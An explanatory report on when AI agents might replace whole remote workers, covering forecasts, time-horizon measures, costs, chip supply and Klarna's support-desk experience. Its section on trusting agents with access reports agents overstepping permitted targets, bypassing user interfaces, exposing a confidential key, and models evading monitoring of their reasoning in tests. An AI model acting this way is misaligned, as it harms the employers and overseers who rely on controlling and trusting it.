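The closest evidence is Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other AI agents working on parts of a large project. To do this, it must be able to divide up work and put it in a sensible order. But subagents have no competing deadlines and don't need persuading, unlike a colleague in the accounts department who has her own work to do and her own view of who caused a billing error.

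How much this matters depends on the job. Many representatives take the next ticket from a queue someone else has organised. An account manager would be harder to replace because they decide which clients need attention, even if each of their tasks were easier.

### Trusting an agent with access

An AI can't take over a support job until the employer gives it the representative's accounts and authority, because the job includes reading customers' records, issuing refunds and making promises that the firm will keep. A cautious employer could have a supervisor approve every refund, but each refund would then take human time again.

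In 2026, AI developers reported that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate fell from 22.0 percent to 2.4 percent, or 1.8 percent with an automatic reviewer. Claude Fable 5.1's rate on the same tasks was 9.5 percent.

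Less dramatic failures could worry an employer just as much. XLANG Lab examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agent bypassed the interface intended for users in about a third of them. Agents also did damage without appearing to notice, for example by exposing a confidential key or filling the computer's disk. They were most likely to overstep when something blocked the normal way of doing a task, whereas a careful assistant would have stopped to ask.

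Astra improves greatly on Sol, and the gap is closing on these measures. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests on its own models, and rare failures are hard to rule out. A model that never misbehaves in 300 trials could still misbehave in as many as 1 percent of cases, which would mean ten incidents a day at a support desk that handles 1,000 tickets daily. Ordinary tickets should cause far fewer problems than tests designed to cause them, but an employer doesn't know how many fewer.

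Overseeing an agent can also be difficult. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI's automatic checks can pause an agent and prompt the user to review an action, which makes the agent safer but again requires a person. At launch, business customers couldn't use Astra until their administrators turned it on.

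Employers have the same problem with new staff, and they usually solve it by extending authority gradually. A firm could let an agent issue refunds of up to $20, count its mistakes for a few months and then raise the limit. This works less well for software because, unlike one employee's carelessness, a flaw in a model can affect every desk that uses it on the same day. Models also change faster than employers can build a record of how each one behaves. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra's successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* about two months after the original, so a firm that upgraded would have to decide how much of the old model's record still applied.

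## How forecasters estimate when whole workers could be replaced

Nobody can directly measure how far AI is from filling a whole job, so forecasters extrapolate from something they can measure, such as the length of the tasks AI completes, or ask well-informed people to guess. Their estimates of when AI could do the work range from 2027 to the next century, but employers may not use it for that work until much later.

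### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results,

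ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is how much its odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80 percent horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, for example, an AI with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours has an 80 percent horizon of about two.

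| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and attributes the GPT-6 Astra figure to the news site The Information.

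The longest horizons are the least certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR tested that model with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. By May 2026, METR was warning that the test couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer tasks.

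The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

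### Projecting the horizon forward

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after time *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the starting horizon and *d* is the doubling time. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A 40-hour week is eight times as long, or three doublings away, which takes 1.5 years at two doublings a year.

Visual computer use was 40 to 100 times behind coding, according to METR research cited in gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), a summary of Anson Ho's experiment with his own job. If it was 100 times behind, coding's five hours would correspond to three minutes, which would have to double 9.6 times to reach a 40-hour week.

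| Starting horizon in early 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (software) | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 3 minutes (visual computer use) | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 9.6 years |

The right-hand column matters because gu-log reports that computer use was improving at about one doubling a year, not two. At that rate, AI would reach a working week of computer use in the mid-2030s.

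The time horizon for software tasks reached a working week about ten months after Opus 4.5 came out, sooner than the 1.5-year projection. The three-minute starting point for computer use also looks out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed about 42 percent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test described earlier, where half the tasks take a person more than 1.6 hours. This score isn't a time horizon, and agents still fail some very short tasks, but the model's time horizon for computer use is probably well above three minutes.

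The early doublings may also be the easiest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that computer use follows the same pattern, but if it does, the 4.8-year projection could fall towards three years.

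### From long tasks to whole jobs

METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives chess as an extreme example of how much the choice of tasks matters, since computers of the 1990s would have had absurdly long horizons on it.

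Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Redwood Research estimates that they are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Everyday work inside AI companies seems to be much harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's for the same models. The METR-style horizon of the best model available in September 2026 was 133 times OpenAI's internal one, which implies that agents there reached 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

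These ratios are rough. METR had not measured many of the newest models, so Naam relies on horizons that others inferred from Epoch's general capability index. Naam also discusses the objection that company staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the gap is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improves as fast as it does on the benchmark, it is only about 18 months behind. Naam thinks it is improving far more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but the disagreement over that rate matters more than the exact size of today's gap.

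METR's November update also covered work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train models for such work, as it is for a representative's decisions about whom to call back.

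It also isn't clear how long a horizon would be enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split up a month's work fairly easily. AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep a project of any size moving, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone understands the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

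The date depends heavily on the required horizon. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and β is 0.6. AI would then complete 80-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability around September 2027, and year-long ones around early 2029. Neither date would apply to support representatives, because their individual tasks are short and their job is hard for other reasons.

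### Rising tides and crashing waves

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a job could become automatable. AI could improve at all the job's tasks together, which the paper calls a rising tide, or its capability could jump abruptly across a narrow set of tasks, a crashing wave that gives workers little warning. The MIT researchers had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations.

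They found little evidence of waves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes their projection that by 2029 AI could reach success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most of the tasks they studied, at a "minimally sufficient quality level".

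A gain of ten percentage points in 15 months can be compatible with METR's doublings, even though it seems slow beside them. When task length hardly affects success, a modest improvement on ordinary tasks can mean a huge increase in the horizon. In METR's formula, an increase in the log odds of success multiplies the horizon by 2^(increase/β), where β measures how steeply success falls with length. Going from 60 to 70 percent raises the log odds by 0.44, which multiplies the horizon by about 1.7 if β is 0.6 and by about 21 if β is 0.1.

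The MIT study covers a much wider range of office work than METR's, so it is a better guide to how AI might spread through a typical digital job. But the researchers studied only text tasks that a language model could attempt, and they judged each task separately. Even an AI with a 95 percent success rate on every task might lack abilities that a worker needs across tasks, such as remembering last month's mistakes. The study's "minimally sufficient" standard is also lower than the Remote Labor Index's.

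### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent about eight months later. Forecasters often fit a logistic curve to scores like these, because it rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off near 100 percent:

*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *t*₀ is the time when the score reaches 50 percent, and *k* sets how fast it rises. The log odds of the score, ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)), rise in a straight line over time, with slope *k*. They were −3.66 at 2.5 percent and −1.67 at 15.8 percent, so *k* is about 0.25 a month. The log odds are zero at 50 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. The curve therefore reaches 50 percent about 7 months after the second score, in early 2027, and 90 percent after about 16 months, in the autumn of 2027.

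Two scores are too few to support such precise dates. A logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit any two rising scores exactly, and no data is left to check the fit. The dates also change a lot when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are exact and comparable | 7 | 16 |
| Half the rise in log odds came from one-off changes | 13 | 31 |
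| Sampling error made the rise look too fast (really 5% to 12%) | 17 | 35 |
| Sampling error made the rise look too slow (really 1% to 21%) | 3 | 9 |
| AI can never pass more than 60% of the projects | 10 | Never |

The second row assumes that the new scaffold and Fable 5's $150 budget caused half of the rise. Half is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much they contributed. The last row shows that logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost the same early in the rise, which is why METR avoids them for its own data.

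Later results show how misleading a single new score could be. The simple curve predicts about 34 percent for October 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1, already available then, scored only 17.9 percent, which would have made the forecast look far too fast. For November the curve predicts about 39 percent, close to the 41.3 percent Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out that month. The November score makes a very slow rise less likely, and 50 percent in 2027 now seems plausible.

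### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers gives two very different dates for what sounds like the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent who was asked about full automation was randomly assigned questions about either tasks or occupations.

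| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% date in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. In both questions, people were also told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the 69-year difference. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it, and they also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

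The order of the questions may have contributed to the difference. Before giving a date for all occupations, people answered about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which would bring the hardest cases to mind. The task question also told people to assume that science continued without major disruption. Respondents may reasonably have thought that an occupation involves more than its listed tasks, but a difference of seven decades is hard to justify that way.

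Another difference in wording had almost as large an effect. Some respondents gave the year by which an event had a 50 percent chance of happening, and others gave its probability by fixed years. For all tasks, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

Neither date forecasts when AI could replace remote workers, because both questions include physical work such as surgery and wiring houses. The survey also predates the AI agents discussed here. It is most useful for showing how much a forecast can depend on the question asked.

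### The LEAP panel and its scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a newer survey, LEAP, in June 2025. Its monthly panel includes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, and 60 people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey found no systematic differences between the groups of experts, which gives little support to the idea that economists are sceptics and AI company staff are optimists.

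One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and condenses years of research into days or weeks. On average, experts answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario and 28 percent for the slow one.

Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, resolve most complaints for a company that adds it to its customer-service team, and load a dishwasher in some homes. They said that anyone expecting less had no suitable option, and that calling this scenario "slow" might make faster progress seem normal. One of the survey's authors replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so people expecting less could still choose the slow one. That is a fair defence of the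 choices offered, but the label could still make faster progress seem normal.

The other criticism was that LEAP had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but at first reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning. The Institute corrected its wording. The 23 percent is therefore a prediction of what share of panelists will choose that scenario. Also, none of the three scenarios is about when AI could fill a whole job.

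### Prediction markets

A market on the website Manifold, *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, resolves to yes if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that someone has built something roughly equal to the drop-in remote worker Aschenbrenner described. A system that one company uses only internally would count. Traders put the chance at 61 percent in December 2024.

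The rule for settling the Manifold question leaves a lot to judgement. Aschenbrenner decides the result if he gives a verdict, and otherwise the question's creator does. One trader who bet on yes put the chance at about 60 percent but said it would fall to roughly 50 percent if Aschenbrenner weren't the judge. Other traders disagreed about whether a system that could do a software engineer's job would be enough, or whether it had to do remote work in general. Manifold also uses play money, so traders lose little by being wrong.

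Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is much easier to settle. In February 2026, traders' median forecast for the best score at the end of the year was about 30 percent, and they gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching 40 percent. The 41.3 percent that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 is above that median but not very surprising given those odds. The market will use the official results from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, so Anthropic's figure may not decide it.

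### When AI speeds up AI research

All these projections could be too late if AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, includes this feedback in its model. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

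In August the group added other ways to estimate the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, then estimates when AI systems doing research without humans would be worth more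 to a company than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolate how well AI chooses research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
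| Extrapolate staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

This agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on recent data about Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. When a noisy estimate is that far from what was expected, part of the difference is usually error. The evidence should move a forecast towards earlier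 dates, but probably by less than it moves when forecasters keep only the simulated futures that match the central estimate.

### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-known argument for a longer wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected remote work to be fully automated around 2045. He argued that AI still lacked several abilities that remote work needs, and that gaining them would take large increases in computing power and data. He also doubted that AI researchers could speed up progress much without more computing power for their experiments. This contradicts the AI Futures Project's forecast. METR's estimate is evidence against his view, though a doubling in speed is far short of an explosion.

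The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Much of their argument is about how slowly organisations change, so it doesn't imply a date for capability. Someone could accept it and still think AI will be able to do a bookkeeper's whole job by 2030. But they also doubt that benchmark results carry over to real work, which is a disagreement about capability. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported.

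### Different definitions and different facts

The dates are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | Made in | What AI would be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | 2026 | Most tasks of lawyers, accountants and similar office workers | 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Every job people could do remotely | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
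| OpenAI | 2026 | AI research under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2026 | Most of the text tasks they studied, at minimally sufficient quality, 80–95% of the time | 2029 |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI research that would go faster without people | Around 2031 |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | Around 2045 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
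| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every occupation, including physical ones | 2116 |

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, a claim he later softened. AI could automate most tasks without being able to replace whole workers, though many people took his claim as a prediction about jobs.

The automated coder, too, may arrive while people still add a great deal, because a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI has only reached what Cotra calls parity. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher, so neither date is an estimate of when an employer could let its last engineer go without loss.

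OpenAI's milestones have a similar problem. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. A system that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many shorter ones, so the two results are compatible, but an intern who failed that often would need a lot of supervision.

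Forecasters' dates differ only partly because of their definitions. Lifland and colleagues' definition is at least as demanding as Erdil's, since it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, yet their dates are almost two decades earlier than his. The two sides also disagree about what will happen, especially whether AI can keep accelerating its own research and whether skill at tasks with checkable results will turn into good judgement. METR's latest results suggest that AI is already speeding up research but that progress in judgement lags behind.

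### How earlier forecasts have done

AI capabilities mostly exceeded forecasts in 2026. On 14 January Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance of it being below 40 hours. By early March she thought that forecast was too low and guessed more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

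There was a bigger surprise in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions, by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

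Bolder forecasts have been too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In autumn 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed more than 97 percent of its projects.

Forecasters who predict benchmark results well may not predict job replacement well. Those who expected fast progress in coding and mathematics have been right more often, so their views deserve more weight than they did in 2024. But computers can check answers most easily in these fields, and nobody yet has a record of correctly predicting when AI would fill a whole job. The clearest early test is Aschenbrenner's forecast for all remote jobs, which can be checked at the end of 2027.

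## How long employers take to replace workers once AI is able

If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right and AI can do every remote job by the end of 2027, support representatives would not lose their jobs immediately. Each employer would first have to find that AI costs less than its staff and obtain enough of it. It would then have to give the AI access to company systems, arrange for someone to check its work and answer for its mistakes, and reorganise the department. It would dismiss people or stop replacing those who leave only after doing this. A few employers could complete the whole process in months, but the last step alone can take years if a firm waits for people to leave.

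### When AI costs less than a worker

For one piece of work, such as a support ticket, AI is cheaper when

*a* + *v* + *qR* < *w*.

Here *a* is the cost of running the AI, *v* is the cost of the time people spend reviewing its work, *q* is the chance of a mistake that the review misses, *R* is the cost of repairing such a mistake, and *w* is the cost of a worker doing the same piece of work.

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and put the running cost at about $6 an hour. One agent wrote 33 tokens a second, at up to $50 per million tokens. The median US support representative earns $21.53 an hour, or about $28 if payroll taxes and benefits add 30 percent. If both take ten minutes to handle a ticket, the representative costs $4.67 and Astra costs $1.00. A supervisor on the same pay who spends one minute checking each ticket adds $0.47. The failure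 rates and repair costs in the table are illustrative.

| Undetected failures | Cost of each repair | Checking per ticket | Total cost of AI per ticket | Cheaper than the $4.67 representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 | 1 minute | $2.27 | Yes |
| 8% | $40 | 1 minute | $4.67 | Equal |
| 15% | $40 | 1 minute | $7.47 | No |
| 2% | $200 | 1 minute | $5.47 | No |
| 2% | $40 | 5 minutes | $4.13 | Barely |

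Reliability matters more here than the price of AI. If Astra were free to run, the highest failure rate the employer could accept would rise only from 8 percent to 10.5 percent. If a typical mistake lost the firm a customer worth $200, the limit would fall to 1.6 percent. People make mistakes too, so the employer should compare the AI's failure rate with the representative's. When their mistakes cost the same to repair, the AI's rate can be up to 8 percentage points higher.

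The actual cost could be lower or higher than $1.00. Astra writes about 20 times as fast as Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks, so it might finish a ticket in much less than ten minutes. But the $6 appears to leave out the charge for text the model reads, such as a customer's history. Running several agents at once also multiplies the cost, and Latent Space often ran 20 to 50. On the long computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, even the cheaper agent cost more per completed task than a representative would earn in the same time.

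Employers can tolerate more mistakes from AI when it does better-paid work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would take an hour and cost $50 to $100. An employer could pay for a lot of checking and still save money.

Once AI reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance also falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the newest models don't get cheaper in the same way. Epoch's calculation for GPT-5 used $10 per million tokens, a fifth of Astra's top rate. The first model that can fill a job may therefore be expensive at release and cheap a year or two later.

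### Whether there are enough chips

An employer can replace its staff with AI only if someone has enough chips to run it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million "digital workers" doing tasks that AI could already do. It estimated that GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted that figure into a number of workers in two ways.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the token output equals that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. By that measure, the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300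 million.

The 2025 estimate assumed OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million by the end of 2025, with about half used for running models and the rest for research and training. It also covers Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a world total of around 20 million. Scaling up the original 7 million in proportion gives the following figures.

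| Chips | H100 equivalents running models | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original estimate | 0.48 million | 7 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 0.87 million | 13 million |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025, if half their chips run models | 3.1 million | 45 million |
| Every AI chip in the world in 2026, if all of them ran models | 20 million | 290 million |

This update assumes that newer models need as much computing per worker as GPT-5 did, which is doubtful, and it has the original's enormous margin of error. The result also depends heavily on how computing power is converted into a number of workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million digital employees worldwide. It assumes that each one writes 57.6 million tokens a month, about 12 times what Epoch's thinking-speed method implies.

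If AI became able to do most remote jobs at once, employers would probably want more of it than the available chips could supply, and its price would rise. In the first row of the cost table, the support desk stops saving money once AI costs more than $20.40 an hour. A firm replacing $75-an-hour engineers could pay far more than that, so the chips would go to engineering work first. Support representatives might then keep their jobs for a while, even though AI could do them.

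This would only delay replacement. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace it would grow tenfold in about 20 months. That pace may not last. Epoch AI notes that annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, and that building it faster would require dramatic economic changes.

### From a cheaper system to an empty desk

Creating accounts for an AI takes an afternoon, but raising its refund limit step by step could take months.

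How much checking an AI agent needs depends on whether its failures are predictable. Arvind Narayanan, whose group at Princeton tests AI agents, explained this in a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If an agent with 70 percent accuracy always fails on the same tasks, a firm can leave those tasks to people, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every result. His group measured reliability through consistency, robustness to small changes, the agent's ability to tell whether it had succeeded, and the damage its failures did. Across models released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed since.

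Legal responsibility delays replacement in some jobs much more than in others. Narayanan says that regulation often prohibits the use of today's AI where it would be productive, sometimes for good reasons. Lawyers and auditors are personally responsible for their work, and an AI can't take on that responsibility unless the law changes. Support representatives have little such protection, because the firm is already responsible for what they promise customers.

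Employers have to pay for redesigning the work before they save any money. At the costs in the table's first row, AI saves $2.40 a ticket, or about $300,000 a year for a team of ten full-time representatives. If connecting the AI to the company's databases and rewriting its procedures costs $500,000, the firm gets its money back in 20 months. A firm with one representative would save $30,000 a year and need almost 17 years to recover the same cost. Large employers are therefore likely to replace workers first, unless small ones can buy a system that works without the redesign.

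The employer then has to reduce its staff. If 20 percent leave each year and the firm hires nobody, the team shrinks by half in about three years and by 90 percent in ten. Layoffs are faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that layoffs bring severance costs, damage morale and remove people whose knowledge helps the firm use AI well.

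Some employers cut jobs before they have a working replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. They also re-examined the job cuts that Block attributed to AI. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and one of its data scientists reported "very limited gains in productivity".

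Official filings attribute almost no layoffs to AI. New York has asked employers since March 2025 to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Firms may prefer not to tick the box, and the filings don't cover jobs cut by leaving vacancies unfilled. But they suggest that executives attribute layoffs to AI more readily in public than on an official form.

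### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-documented attempt to replace support staff with AI. In February 2024, it announced that its new chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it expected a gain of $40 million, according to Fortune (2024). It had stopped hiring for customer service.

In May 2025, Klarna went back to hiring human agents. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that service quality had declined and customers were dissatisfied. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna says customer satisfaction didn't fall. Many people took the rehiring as proof that the experiment had failed. International Business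 Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and Ford among companies that brought people back after AI disappointed them.

But Klarna kept expanding the AI's role. By November 2025, it said the AI did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Its quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Because the number of active customers grew 32 percent, the cost per customer fell by about 10 percent, which is a real saving but much smaller than Klarna's claim suggests.

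By May 2026, Klarna's AI was handling 80 percent of the chats, according to the consultancy WhiteSight (2026). The share left for people had fallen from a third to a fifth in over two years, while the underlying models improved enormously. The remaining chats are probably the hardest, so Klarna's experience fits the idea that the last part of a job takes longest to automate. It can't show what would happen with an AI that could handle every chat, because Klarna hasn't had one.

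Klarna has shrunk mainly by not replacing workers who leave. Its chief executive said it relied on attrition of about 20 percent a year rather than layoffs, Fortune (2026) reports, although Customer Experience Dive says it also laid off workers in 2024. Klarna (2026) reports that its total headcount has fallen 49 percent since the end of 2022, which matches three years of 20 percent attrition with no replacements. The total covers every department, so AI in customer service can explain only part of the fall.

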